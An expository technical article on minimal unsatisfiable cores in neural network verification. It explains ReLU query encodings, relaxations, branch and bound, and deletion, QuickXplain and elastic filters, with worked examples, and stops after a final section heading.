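# Minimal unsatisfiable cores in neural network verification

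## How verifying a neural network becomes a search over constraints

Neural network verification is the task of proving that a trained network behaves acceptably on every input in a given range. The field borrows its methods from program verification, where a programmer can define exactly what a factorial routine should return. Albarghouthi notes in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) that nobody can define a picture of a cat that precisely. Verifiers therefore check narrower properties. One is robustness, which requires that small changes to an image not change its label. Another is safety, which requires, for example, that a collision-avoidance network turn the aircraft right when an intruder approaches from the left.

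A successful proof shows that a set of constraints has no solution. Often a few of those constraints already contradict one another, and a contradictory subset like this is called an unsatisfiable core, or unsat core.

### The network and the query

A feed-forward neural network computes in layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant, and passes the result $z$ through an activation function. Most verification work concerns the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs $\max(0, z)$. A ReLU neuron is in its active phase when $z$ is at least zero, and outputs $z$. It is in its inactive phase when $z$ is negative, and outputs zero. (Both phases give the same output at $z = 0$, so that point can be assigned to either.) If every neuron's phase is fixed, the whole network computes a single linear function of its input, and almost everything below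 relies on this.

Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, define a verification query for a network $f$ as a pair of regions $(\mathcal{X}, \mathcal{Y})$, where $\mathcal{X}$ contains the allowed inputs and $\mathcal{Y}$ the bad outputs. The query is satisfiable (SAT) if some $x$ in $\mathcal{X}$ has $f(x)$ in $\mathcal{Y}$, and that input is a counterexample to the property. If there is no such input, the query is unsatisfiable (UNSAT), which proves that the property holds.

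For robustness around an image $a$, the region $\mathcal{X}$ contains every image in which each pixel differs from the corresponding pixel of $a$ by at most a small $\epsilon$. An output is bad if any wrong label scores at least as high as the right one.

### Writing the query down

Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, list what a counterexample would have to satisfy. Write $x_0$ for the input, $z_i$ for the values in layer $i$ before the ReLU and $x_i$ for the values after it:

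$$
\begin{aligned}
&l_0 \le x_0 \le u_0 && \text{(input bounds)}\\
&z_i = W_i x_{i-1} + b_i && \text{(one linear equation per neuron)}\\
&x_i = \max(0, z_i) && \text{(the two-phase condition of each ReLU)}\\
&z_n \le 0 && \text{(the negated property)}
\end{aligned}
$$

The last line assumes a property of the form "the output is positive". Adding a few layers to the end of the network puts any and/or combination of linear inequalities into that form.

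Their running example is small enough to solve by hand. Two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ each range over $[-2, 2]$. Two neurons receive $z_p = x_1 + x_2$ and $z_q = -x_1 - x_2$ and output $p = \max(0, z_p)$ and $q = \max(0, z_q)$. The network's output is $y = -p - q$. The property to prove is $y > -5$, so the verifier adds the constraint $y \le -5$ and looks for a solution. There is none, since $y$ equals $-|x_1 + x_2|$ and never drops below $-4$, but a verifier has to establish this mechanically.

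Three of the four groups of constraints are linear. Alone, they would form a linear program, and standard solvers can quickly find a solution or report that none exists, even for large programs. The ReLU constraints make the problem hard because each one allows two cases, either $z \ge 0$ and $x = z$, or $z \le 0$ and $x = 0$. A variable $\delta$ that must be 0 or 1 can encode this choice, which allows a general mixed-integer solver to handle the whole problem, but the difficulty remains because the solver must still choose the value of each $\delta$.

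### The triangle relaxation

A relaxation swaps the choice for something linear and looser, which allows every true behavior of the neuron and some false ones. The standard one comes from Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*. Suppose that $z$ lies between a lower bound $l$ and an upper bound $u$. If $l \ge 0$ the neuron is always active, and if $u \le 0$ it is always inactive (or sits at zero), so in both cases the exact behavior is linear already. The remaining neurons, with $l < 0 < u$, are unstable, and for these Ehlers uses

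$$
x \ge 0, \qquad x \ge z, \qquad x \le \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}.
$$

In the plane of $z$ and $x$, the three inequalities enclose a triangle with corners $(l, 0)$, $(0, 0)$ and $(u, u)$. The true ReLU follows the triangle's two lower sides. The error is largest at $z = 0$, where the neuron should output 0 but the relaxation allows any value up to $-ul/(u-l)$. Narrowing the range of $z$ shrinks the triangle and reduces this error.

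The bounds $l$ and $u$ come from propagating the input ranges forward through the layers. In the small example, both $z_p$ and $z_q$ lie in $[-4, 4]$, so $p$ and $q$ lie in $[0, 4]$. Plain interval arithmetic then puts $y$ in $[-8, 0]$, which does not rule out $y \le -5$. The triangle relaxation gives a tighter bound, because it requires $p \le (z_p + 4)/2$ and $q \le (z_q + 4)/2$. Since $z_p + z_q = 0$, adding these inequalities gives $p + q \le 4$. Hence $y \ge -4$, which contradicts $y \le -5$, so the query is UNSAT.

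If the relaxed constraints have no solution, neither do the true ones, but a solution to the relaxed constraints may be spurious. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), published a few months before Ehlers's paper, used a cruder upper limit, $x \le u$, in place of the slanted side. Under that relaxation, the small example has the solution $x_1 = x_2 = 0$, $p = 1$, $q = 4$, $y = -5$. No run of the network could produce this solution, so something other than the relaxation has to exclude it.

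### Branch and bound

That something is case analysis, organized as a search tree. Its root is the original query, and the loop runs as follows.

1. Take an open subproblem and compute bounds on every neuron, given the phases decided so far.
2. Test the relaxed constraints, either with a linear program or by bound propagation, which carries linear upper and lower bounds through the layers without calling a solver. If the test shows that no solution exists, close this leaf.
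3. If the test turns up an input that produces a bad output in the real network, stop and answer SAT.
4. Otherwise pick an unstable neuron and split. One child receives $z \ge 0$ and $x = z$, the other $z \le 0$ and $x = 0$. Both go back to step 1.

When no open subproblem remains, every leaf is infeasible and the answer is UNSAT.

With the cruder relaxation, the small example needs one split, on the first neuron. If it is inactive, then $p = 0$ and $y = -q \ge -4$, so that leaf closes. If it is active, then $z_p \ge 0$, so $z_q = -z_p \le 0$. The second neuron is then inactive without being split, and $y = -p \ge -4$ closes the other leaf. This effect matters a great deal on real networks, where Katz and colleagues often found that once about 10% of the ReLUs had been split, tighter bounds fixed the phases of all the rest.

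A subproblem's path is the list of phase decisions from the root to that subproblem. A leaf closes because the decisions on its path contradict the query, but the contradiction may well involve only three out of forty decisions. Those three form an unsat core, which a verifier can store as a conflict clause, a rule against making that combination of decisions again.

Besides splitting neurons, Bunel and colleagues split the input region into smaller boxes, which works well for networks with a handful of inputs but badly for image networks with thousands. A verifier that splits only inputs makes no phase decisions, so it cannot produce the kind of core that consists of them.

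### How large the tree gets

With $n$ unstable neurons there are $2^n$ combinations of phases, and in the worst case the tree has a leaf for each. On ACAS Xu, the oldest realistic benchmark, the search stays far below that limit but still takes a lot of work. ACAS Xu is a set of 45 small networks that form an early prototype of a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has five inputs (distance, angles and speeds), five outputs (one score per turning advisory) and 300 ReLUs, so it has roughly $10^{90}$ phase combinations.

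Katz and colleagues checked ten properties on these networks. The first limits the score of the "clear of conflict" advisory when an intruder is far away and much slower. Reluplex proved it on 41 networks, using about 1.5 million splits and 110 hours of computing in total, and timed out on the other four. The third property, about an intruder directly ahead, took only 52,080 splits over 42 networks. Across the properties that Reluplex settled, the deepest path in a tree averaged between 21 and 69 decisions, far below 300, so the search discarded nearly all of the space.

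No known method avoids the exponential worst case. In the same paper, Katz and colleagues prove that the verification problem is NP-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check. A proposed counterexample can be checked quickly by running it through the network. To prove hardness, they translate 3-SAT, the classic problem of satisfying a list of three-way "or" clauses, into a network. If $q_1, q_2, q_3$ are 0 or 1, the expression $1 - \max(0, 1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3)$ is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise, so a single ReLU computes a clause. Requiring the $n$ clause values to add up to $n$ makes every clause true.

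The construction must still restrict each input to 0 or 1, since a query can only specify ranges. The printed version has an error. It requires $\max(0, \epsilon - x) + \max(0, x - 1 + \epsilon)$ to lie in $[0, \epsilon]$, but every $x$ between 0 and 1 satisfies this, including $x = 1/2$. The result still holds because one ReLU is enough to fix the error. For $x$ between 0 and 1, the condition $x - \max(0, 2x - 1) = 0$ holds only when $x$ is 0 or 1.

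A SAT answer comes with an input that anyone can check, whereas an UNSAT answer depends on the whole proof tree. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons not to trust an UNSAT answer without checking it: verifiers have bugs, and rounding errors in their floating-point arithmetic can lead them to close a leaf that should have stayed open.

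### Benchmarks and tools

Most measurements in this field use ACAS Xu, networks trained on MNIST (784-pixel images of handwritten digits), or the benchmarks of VNN-COMP, a competition between verifiers held every year since 2020. The organizers run all tools on hardware of equal cost, with a time limit for each query. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a main track of 3,373 queries. ACAS Xu accounts for 186 of them, each with a limit of 116 seconds, and the track's MNIST networks include some with seven layers of 250 neurons.

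One 2026 benchmark, Relusplitter, rewrites a network into an equivalent one in which previously stable neurons are unstable. The proof gets harder even though the function and the property stay the same, so a good part of the difficulty comes from the encoding rather than from what the network computes. Another 2026 benchmark comes from image classifiers trained to be easy to verify. Of its 60,000 robustness queries, 2,994 were still open after 1,000 seconds with the strongest verifier available, and a single wide network accounted for almost half of these.

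Verifiers fall roughly into two families. The first grew out of logic solvers, in particular satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, which combine a solver for true/false formulas with a procedure for arithmetic. Reluplex belongs to this family, as does its successor, Marabou. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes Marabou as a complete procedure that splits on ReLU phases and can produce a proof of an UNSAT answer. Marabou came second in the 2023 competition, ahead of every other tool that ran without a graphics processor. NeuralSAT, a newer verifier in the same family, learns conflict clauses as it searches.

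The second family starts from bound propagation, which takes little compute and runs on thousands of subproblems in parallel on a graphics processor. Plain bound propagation could not take full account of a split (step 4), so verifiers used to fall back on slow linear programs. Wang, Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, removed the need for these programs by encoding the splits through adjustable parameters, which the verifier tunes to make the bounds as tight as possible. They measured speed-ups of up to three orders of magnitude over branch and bound with linear programs. The tool built on this method, α,β-CROWN, won in 2026 with 1,982 UNSAT and 1,182 SAT answers in the main track.

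The families overlap. Marabou propagates bounds at every new node of its search tree, and Bunel and colleagues show that Reluplex and Ehlers's solver are special cases of branch and bound.

NeuralSAT finished second in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), and fourth in 2026. Both reports list the same version of its code, so the drop more likely reflects improvements in its competitors than a weakness in learning from conflicts. In 2026 it still gave more UNSAT answers than third-placed PyRAT, 1,639 against 1,586, but the organizers marked 94 of its results as incorrect or lacking a counterexample, and the penalty for an incorrect result is fifteen times the reward for a correct one.

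## What an unsat core is and what makes one minimal

Verifiers that learn conflict clauses, such as NeuralSAT, must identify a set of decisions on a closed path that caused the contradiction. There is often more than one such set, and the sets can differ in size, so "unsat core" and "minimal" need exact definitions.

We split the constraints into background constraints $B$, which always stay, and constraints $S$, which are candidates for removal. On a closed path, $S$ usually consists of the phase decisions. Suppose that $B$ and $S$ together have no solution.

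- An unsat core is any subset $C$ of $S$ for which $B \cup C$ has no solution.
- A core $C$ is minimal if, for every constraint $c$ in it, $B \cup (C \setminus \{c\})$ has a solution.
- A core is smallest if no other core has fewer constraints.

Every smallest core is minimal, since otherwise one could remove a constraint and get a smaller core, but a minimal core need not be smallest.

*Hypergraph Neural Networks Accelerate MUS Enumeration* (2026) states minimality in this one-at-a-time form. It treats the solver as an oracle that returns only "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable", so the definition works for any kind of constraint. *Computing Minimal Sets on Propositional Formulae I* (2014) instead requires every proper subset of the core to have a solution. The two conditions are equivalent because any proper subset of $C$ lies inside $C \setminus \{c\}$ for some $c$, so any solution of $C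 \setminus \{c\}$ also solves the subset. For a core of ten constraints, it is therefore enough to check ten subsets instead of all 1,023 proper subsets.

*Graph Pruning for Enumeration of Minimal Unsatisfiable Subsets* (2024) defines a constraint as critical for a core if removing it makes the core satisfiable. A core is minimal exactly when all its constraints are critical.

### Names for the same thing

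A minimal core has different names in different fields. Researchers who work on Boolean formulas mostly call it a "minimal unsatisfiable subset" or "subformula" (MUS), although *A Scalable Algorithm for Minimal Unsatisfiable Core Extraction* (Dershowitz, Hanna and Nadel, 2006) uses "minimal unsatisfiable core" (MUC). In linear programming it is usually called an irreducible infeasible subsystem, or subset (IIS), which *On the Maximum Feasible Subsystem Problem, IISs and IIS-hypergraphs* (Amaldi, Pfetsch and Trotter, 2002) defines as an infeasible system whose proper subsystems are all feasible.

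In *A Branch and Bound Algorithm for Extracting Smallest Minimal Unsatisfiable Subformulas*, Liffiton, Mneimneh and colleagues (2008) use "minimal" for a core that cannot shrink any further and "minimum" for one with the fewest members, which they abbreviate as SMUS. Li and Li (2025), in *MUC-G4*, a method for re-verifying a network after compression, define a minimal core correctly but call it the smallest one in their introduction. They also write "the" minimal core, although there can be more than one.

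"Core" has two meanings. In *Computing Small Unsatisfiable Cores in Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, Cimatti, Griggio and Sebastiani (2014) use it for a set of clauses from the whole formula. They use "theory conflict set" for the contradictory subset that the arithmetic procedure returns when it rejects one combination of choices. In neural network verification, "core" mostly means a theory conflict set, because the goal is to find a contradiction among the decisions on one path.

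### Choosing the background

General-purpose solvers let the user decide what counts as background. In SMT-LIB (2026), the standard input language for SMT solvers, the user can label assertions. A reported core lists only labelled assertions, and the solver keeps every unlabelled one in place. Under the standard, the listed assertions must contradict the unlabelled ones, but the list need not be minimal. *Constrained Counting and Sampling* (2018) describes the same arrangement for true/false formulas and calls the part that always stays the "remainder".

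The optimizer Gurobi has an equivalent switch, and Gurobi's *How do I focus an IIS on actionable model elements* explains it with a production plan. A factory can make at most 10 units of one product today, and two customers want 8 and 5. The planner cannot change today's capacity, so the example puts the capacity limits and the shipping rules in the background, and Gurobi returns the two demands as the core. The forced background also includes shipping limits for a second product, which have nothing to do with the shortage. Such a core is minimal only with respect to the constraints that the solver was allowed to remove.

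In neural network verification, the network's equations, the input bounds and the bad output are the same at every leaf of the search tree. Only the phase decisions differ, so the verifier can reuse a conflict clause made of phase decisions elsewhere in the tree. Most cores in this field therefore contain only phase decisions.

*PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) makes the division explicit. It couples a solver for true/false formulas to Marabou. Only the neurons' phases become true/false variables, and Marabou handles all other constraints internally. When a path closes, the analysis finds input constraints and decisions that suffice for the contradiction, but only the decisions go into the conflict clause. Li and Li's formal definition has no background, since it describes a core as a set of assertions that is contradictory by itself. In their worked example, however, they keep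 the root of the tree, meaning the query, throughout, and delete phase decisions from a path of three until one is left.

A core can also serve as an explanation if the removable constraints fix each input feature to its value in one particular image, and the background contains the network, the allowed range of every feature and the condition that the label changes. A core is then a set of features whose values guarantee the label, whatever allowed values the other features take. Elsaleh and colleagues call a minimal core of this kind a minimal sufficient feature set.

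### A network with three neurons

Let the inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ each range over $[-1, 1]$, and let

$$
h_1 = \max(0, x_1), \quad h_2 = \max(0, x_2), \quad h_3 = \max(0, x_1 + x_2), \quad y = h_1 + h_2 + h_3 .
$$

The bad output is $y \ge 1.5$. On one path, the verifier has decided that all three neurons are inactive. The background consists of the input bounds, the network with its exact ReLU conditions, and the bad output. A set of decisions is a core if the largest $y$ it permits is below 1.5.

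If neuron 3 is inactive, then $x_1 + x_2 \le 0$. At most one input can be positive, and it is at most 1, so $y \le 1$. This single decision is a core. If neurons 1 and 2 are both inactive, then neither input is positive, so their sum isn't positive either, and $y = 0$. These two decisions are also a core. Neither decision is enough alone, because the input $(0, 1)$ gives $y = 2$ with neuron 1 inactive, and $(1, 0)$ gives $y = 2$ with neuron 2 inactive. With no decisions, the input $(1, 1)$ gives $y = 4$.

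The minimal cores are therefore {3 inactive} and {1 inactive, 2 inactive}, and {3 inactive} is the smallest. Adding any decision to {3 inactive} also gives a core, so five of the eight subsets of the path are cores. Yet no decision is critical on the full path, so we can't single out one decision as the cause of the contradiction. If we remove the decision on neuron 3, the other two still give a contradiction, and if we remove either of those, the decision on neuron 3 is still enough.

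To make the path satisfiable again, we must break both minimal cores by dropping neuron 3 and either neuron 1 or neuron 2. Each of these pairs is a minimal correction subset, a set of constraints whose removal restores a solution and from which nothing can be left out. Liffiton and colleagues use a general form of this relation. Every minimal correction subset contains at least one constraint from each minimal core, and leaving out any of its constraints would miss some core. The same holds with cores and correction subsets swapped, so a program that has listed all of one kind can compute all of the other.

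For the same network, the minimal cores depend on which constraints are in the background. At the input $(-1, -1)$, all three neurons are inactive. Suppose the removable constraints are now $x_1 = -1$ and $x_2 = -1$ instead of the phases. Fixing $x_1 = -1$ makes neurons 1 and 3 inactive for any $x_2$, so $y \le 1$. Each input constraint is now a minimal core by itself.

The choice of background can also change which core is smallest, so comparing core sizes means little unless the background is known. Suppose the four input bounds are removable along with the phase decisions. The core {1 inactive, 2 inactive} needs no input bounds, since $y = 0$ for all non-positive inputs. Neuron 3's phase decision is no longer enough by itself, because $(2, -2)$ satisfies $x_1 + x_2 \le 0$ and gives $y = 2$. Completing that core takes two bounds, for example $x_1 \le 1$ and $x_2 \le 1$. It then has three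 constraints, so the smallest core is now {1 inactive, 2 inactive}, which has two.

### In what sense a minimal core is smaller

Every core contains a minimal core, which can be found by removing constraints until no more can be removed without making the rest satisfiable. This process ends because the core is finite. The minimal core is no larger than the core that contains it, but this is the only general guarantee about size. A minimal core can be larger than a non-minimal core that does not contain it. For example, if $\{a\}$ and $\{b, c, d\}$ are the only minimal cores, then $\{a, b\}$ is not minimal but has fewer members than $\{b, c, d\}$.

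This happens in a network only slightly larger than the last one. Take three inputs in $[-1, 1]$, one neuron for each, and a fourth neuron that receives $x_1 + x_2 + x_3$. The output is again the sum of the four neurons, and the bad output is $y \ge 1.5$. Making neuron 4 inactive is a core by itself, because the inputs then sum to at most 0, so the positive ones add up to at most 1. Making the first three neurons inactive is also a core, because it gives $y = 0$. No two of these three decisions are enough, because the remaining input can be 1 while the other two are 0, which gives $y = 2$. The minimal cores have one and three members, while {1 inactive, 4 inactive} is a non-minimal core with two.

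Liffiton and colleagues give an unsatisfiable eleven-clause formula whose three minimal cores have four, five and six clauses. Adding any other clause to the four-clause core gives a five-clause core that is not minimal, even though it is smaller than the six-clause minimal core. Which minimal core a tool reports may depend only on the order in which it tries to remove constraints. On the three-neuron path, trying to remove neuron 1's constraint first leads to {3 inactive}, while trying neuron 3's first leads to the two-constraint core.

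Isac and colleagues address this choice in their work on shortening verifiers' proofs by removing lemmas, the tighter bounds that the verifier derived along the way. A leaf's proof is a weighted sum of bounds that reaches a contradiction with some margin to spare, and removing a lemma uses up a known part of that margin. Suppose the margin is 1.0 and removing three lemmas would use up 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9 of it, respectively. Starting with the lemma that uses the least margin removes two lemmas and keeps one, the fewest possible. Starting with the 0.9 lemma leaves a margin of 0.1, so the other two must stay, and the result is minimal but not smallest.

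Isac and colleagues prove that the cheapest-first order keeps the fewest lemmas for any one set of weights. They also offer an order that first tries to drop lemmas that depend on many others, since this may make the others unnecessary. The resulting set is still guaranteed to be minimal, but not to be the smallest. Both guarantees apply only to a single leaf of the proof tree and a single set of weights. Several leaves can share a lemma, so removing it from one leaf's proof doesn't shrink the whole proof if another leaf still uses it. Different weights might also give a proof of the same leaf that needs fewer lemmas.

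Listing all the minimal cores to pick the best one is impractical in general, because there can be exponentially many. For example, suppose a network has 40 inputs in $[-1, 1]$, each with its own neuron, and $y$ is the sum of the neurons' outputs, with $y \ge 20.5$ as the bad output. If $k$ neurons are inactive, $y$ can reach $40 - k$, so any 20 "inactive" decisions contradict the query, but no 19 do. A path with all 40 neurons inactive therefore has $\binom{40}{20}$ minimal cores, about 138 billion. They are all the same size, so in this example it would not matter which one the verifier kept.

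Complexity theory also separates finding a minimal core from finding a smallest one. Liffiton and colleagues cite a result by Papadimitriou and Wolfe that recognizing a minimal unsatisfiable formula is $D^P$-complete, which means it is as hard as deciding both whether one formula is satisfiable and whether another, unrelated formula is unsatisfiable. Both kinds of question appear in the definition of a minimal core, since the core must have no solution and each reduced set must have one. Finding a smallest core adds a search over subsets. Niskanen, Mustonen and colleagues (2022) report in *Computing Smallest MUSes of Quantified Boolean Formulas* that deciding whether a propositional formula has an unsatisfiable core of at most a given size is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete, which most complexity theorists believe to be harder still.

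The gap is wider for linear constraints. A linear program can quickly test whether a set of constraints is satisfiable, so checking that a core of $k$ constraints is minimal takes $k + 1$ quick tests, one for the core and one for each removal. But Amaldi and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a core within any constant factor of the smallest. The theorem concerns linear systems in general, so such an algorithm might still exist for the particular systems that ReLU networks produce. In practice, tools compute minimal cores instead. According to Gurobi, the IIS it returns may not be the one with the fewest constraints, though its algorithm favors small ones.

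### How the relaxation changes the core

So far the network in the background has been exact. A verifier that tests a path with a linear program replaces the ReLU condition of each undecided neuron with the triangle relaxation. In the three-neuron network, the initial bounds are $[-1, 1]$ for what neurons 1 and 2 receive and $[-2, 2]$ for what neuron 3 receives. The upper sides of the triangles are

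$$
h_1 \le \frac{x_1 + 1}{2}, \qquad h_2 \le \frac{x_2 + 1}{2}, \qquad h_3 \le \frac{x_1 + x_2 + 2}{2}.
$$

A decided neuron has $h = 0$ and a non-positive input, as before. Maximizing $y$ for every set of decisions, while keeping the initial bounds, gives these values:

| Neurons decided inactive | Largest $y$, exact network | Largest $y$, triangle relaxation |
|---|---|---|
| none | 4 | 4 |
| 1 (or 2) | 2 | 2.5 |
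| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 (or 2 and 3) | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 |

For the bad output $y \ge 1.5$, any row with a value below 1.5 is a core, and both columns give the same minimal cores. If the bad output is $y \ge 0.8$ instead, {1 inactive, 2 inactive} is the only minimal core in the exact network. The decision on neuron 3 is no longer enough by itself, because the input $(1, -1)$ gives $y = 1$. Under the relaxation, only the last row is below 0.8, so all three decisions are necessary.

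The decision on neuron 3 is redundant in the exact network because it follows from the other two decisions. It does not follow in the relaxation, which allows $x_1 = x_2 = 0$ with $h_3 = 1$, although the real neuron outputs 0 there.

The relaxed core is also a core of the exact problem. Li and Li state the general lemma that when some ReLU constraints are replaced by their linear relaxations, any unsat core of the relaxed problem is also an unsat core of the original. To prove this for cores made of phase decisions, let $B$ be the exact background, $B'$ the relaxed one, and $C$ a core of the relaxed problem. The triangle contains every input-output pair its ReLU can produce, so any solution of $B \cup C$ also solves $B' \cup C$. Since $B' \cup C$ has no solution, $B \cup C$ has none either, and $C$ is a core of the exact problem.

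A core that is minimal in the relaxed problem may not be minimal in the exact one, because minimality also requires a solution to exist when any one decision is removed. In the exact network, {1 inactive, 2 inactive} is minimal because the real inputs $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$ each give $y = 2$ when one of the decisions is removed. Showing that the relaxed core of three decisions is minimal requires a solution without the decision on neuron 3, and the only such solutions are spurious. A minimal core of the relaxed problem always contains a minimal core of the exact one, but it may also contain unnecessary decisions.

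For the same reason, every core under a loose relaxation is still a core under a tighter one, so the smallest core either stays the same size or shrinks. In the example, recomputing the bounds shrinks it. Once neurons 1 and 2 are inactive, the input to neuron 3 lies in $[-2, 0]$. Neuron 3 is then inactive without a decision, so the core of two is a core again.

Recomputed bounds can produce a false core, though, because they depend on decisions. In the $y \ge 1.5$ example, a verifier might derive "neuron 3 is inactive" from the first two decisions, add it to the background, and then try dropping the decision on neuron 2. With $h_3 = 0$ still in force, $y$ cannot exceed 1, so {1 inactive} looks like a core. The resulting conflict clause would exclude the input $(-0.1, 1)$, a genuine counterexample with $y = 1.9$. The clause is safe only if the bounds in the relaxation follow from the background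 alone, or if the verifier tracks which decisions each derived bound depends on.

Another reason to prefer a shorter core, according to Li and Li, is that it takes less time to check. With phase decisions, however, a shorter core can take longer to check, because each decision removed leaves one more neuron to relax. For $y \ge 0.8$, a single linear program with the initial bounds refutes all three decisions together, but to refute the first two alone, the verifier must recompute bounds or split on neuron 3.

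Minimality in the exact sense is the wrong target for a verifier for a more basic reason. If a query is UNSAT, the exact background has no solution even before any decisions, so every set of decisions is a core and only the empty set is minimal. The three-neuron query does not show this problem because both versions are SAT, since $(1, 1)$ gives $y = 4$. SMT-LIB suggests leaving assertions unlabelled when the user is sure that they are satisfiable together, but a verifier cannot assume this about the background, because it is run to determine whether the background is satisfiable.

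When a property holds, a minimal core contains decisions only because the test is too weak to refute the query without them. In the two-neuron example of Bunel and colleagues, the triangle relaxation refutes the query without any splits, so the minimal core is empty on every path. The cruder relaxation from *Reluplex* needs a split on the first neuron, so on the path where that neuron is inactive, the minimal core contains only the decision that makes it inactive. A reported core is minimal for the test that closed the leaf, and another verifier with better bounds may find a smaller one on the same path.

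## Shrinking a core by repeated solver calls

Any test that can refute a path can also shrink its core. The verifier removes one decision, runs the test again, and checks whether the remaining decisions are still contradictory. This procedure is not specific to neural networks, and most of the methods and measurements come from linear programming and Boolean satisfiability (SAT) solving.

### The deletion filter

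Chinneck (2007), in *Feasibility and Infeasibility in Optimization*, gives the simplest method, the deletion filter, as one loop over an infeasible set of constraints. For each constraint in turn:

1. Drop it temporarily and test whether the remaining constraints, with the background, have a solution.
2. If they do, put the constraint back for good.
3. If they don't, delete the constraint for good.

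On the three-neuron path, where a core must keep $y$ below 1.5, the filter takes three tests. These two orders lead to different minimal cores.

| Test | Starting with decision 1 | Starting with decision 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | drop 1: {2, 3} gives $y \le 1$, so delete 1 | drop 3: {1, 2} gives $y = 0$, so delete 3 |
| 2 | drop 2: {3} gives $y \le 1$, so delete 2 | drop 1: {2} allows $y = 2$, so keep 1 |
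| 3 | drop 3: no decisions, $y = 4$ is possible, so keep 3 | drop 2: {1} allows $y = 2$, so keep 2 |
| Result | {3 inactive} | {1 inactive, 2 inactive} |

One pass guarantees a minimal core. Suppose the filter kept a constraint $c$ because the set without $c$ had a solution. Later steps only delete constraints, so the same solution still satisfies every remaining constraint except $c$, and $c$ is still critical at the end.

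According to Chinneck, when there are several minimal cores, the filter returns the one whose first member comes latest in the test order. A verifier can therefore favor keeping decisions near the root of the search tree by testing the deepest decisions first.

A set of $n$ constraints takes $n$ tests, whatever the size of the core. These tests are relatively quick for linear programs, because each program differs from the last by one constraint and the solver can restart from the previous solution. Chinneck reports that the whole filter usually takes a small fraction of the time needed to detect the infeasibility initially. The filter is slow for mixed-integer programs, because every test may need its own branch-and-bound tree.

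Many solvers return a core along with an "infeasible" answer, and the filter can then delete everything outside that core at once. *Core Minimization in SAT-based Abstraction* (Belov, Chen and colleagues, 2013) describes this step as part of the most efficient tools for extracting cores from true/false formulas.

### Adding and halving

The additive method instead adds constraints one by one until the set becomes infeasible. The last constraint added must belong to a core, so the method keeps it and starts adding again from the kept constraints alone. It stops when the kept constraints are infeasible by themselves. With the order 1, 2, 3, the three-neuron path becomes infeasible once decision 2 is added to decision 1, so the method returns {1 inactive, 2 inactive}, whereas the deletion filter returned {3 inactive} for the same order.

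Chinneck runs both methods on seven constraints whose only minimal core has three members. The deletion filter takes 7 tests and the additive method takes 15. The additive method does better when the core is small and is near the front of the list.

QuickXplain, which Ulrich Junker proposed in 2004, tests constraints in blocks. Rodler (2020), in *Understanding the QuickXPlain Algorithm*, supplied a correctness proof, which nobody had published in the sixteen years since. After checking that the full set is infeasible and the background alone is not, the algorithm works recursively:

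1. Split the constraints into two halves, $A_1$ and $A_2$.
2. Test $A_1$ with the background. If it is infeasible, discard all of $A_2$. Otherwise, search $A_2$ in the same way, with $A_1$ added to the background, and call the result $X_2$.
3. If $X_2$ is not empty, test it with the original background. If that is infeasible, $X_2$ is the core.
4. Otherwise, search $A_1$ with $X_2$ added to the background, and return what this finds together with $X_2$.

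If the search narrows to a single constraint and the background is feasible, it returns that constraint. On the three-neuron path, if the first half contains decisions 1 and 2, one test discards decision 3, and two more tests show that neither remaining decision is enough on its own.

Suppose the core has $k$ members. The recursion only goes deeper into a block that contains one of them, so at most $k$ blocks stay open at each level of halving, and each open block leads to at most two more tests. Adding up the levels gives a bound of about

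$$
2k \log_2 \frac{n}{k} + 2k
$$

tests. For 64 decisions and a core of two, that is 24 tests instead of 64. For a core of 16 it is 96, which is worse than deleting one at a time. The break-even point is at $k = n/8$, though QuickXplain often beats its bound when the core's members sit next to each other in the list.

### The elastic filter

The tests above return only "feasible" or "infeasible". A linear program can also measure how far the constraints are from being satisfiable together, and the elastic filter uses this measurement. Chinneck and Dravnieks developed the filter in *Locating Minimal Infeasible Constraint Sets in Linear Programs* (1991) to help people find the mistake in a large model with no solution.

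1. Give each removable constraint its own slack variable, so that $g(x) \le b$ becomes $g(x) \le b + e$ with $e \ge 0$.
2. Find the solution with the smallest total slack.
3. Enforce every constraint that had to stretch ($e > 0$) by removing its slack for good.
4. Repeat from step 2 until there is no solution.

The enforced constraints form a core, because a constraint that still has its slack can always be satisfied and so cannot cause the contradiction. Ehlers's solver Planet and *DEEPCDCL* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) apply the elastic filter to phase decisions.

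Each solution stretches at least one member of every minimal core, since otherwise it would satisfy a contradictory set. The filter therefore enforces at least one more member of the smallest core each round. If the smallest core has $k$ members, the program becomes infeasible after at most $k$ rounds, which makes the filter good at finding small cores. But it also enforces members of other cores.

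The three-neuron path shows the problem. With the triangle relaxation in the background, the decision "neuron $i$ is inactive" is the constraint $h_i \le 0$, and its elastic version is $h_i \le e_i$. The outputs must add up to at least 1.5, so the total slack must be at least 1.5. The input $(0.75, 0)$ reaches this minimum, with $h_1 = h_3 = 0.75$ and $h_2 = 0$. The filter enforces decisions 1 and 3, finds the next program infeasible, and returns {1 inactive, 3 inactive}, even though decision 1 is unnecessary.

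Every optimal solution has to break both {3 inactive} and {1 inactive, 2 inactive}, so it always stretches decision 3 and at least one of decisions 1 and 2. The output is therefore never minimal on this path, whichever optimal solution the solver returns. A deletion pass over the output makes it minimal, which takes two tests here.

### Cores from SAT solvers

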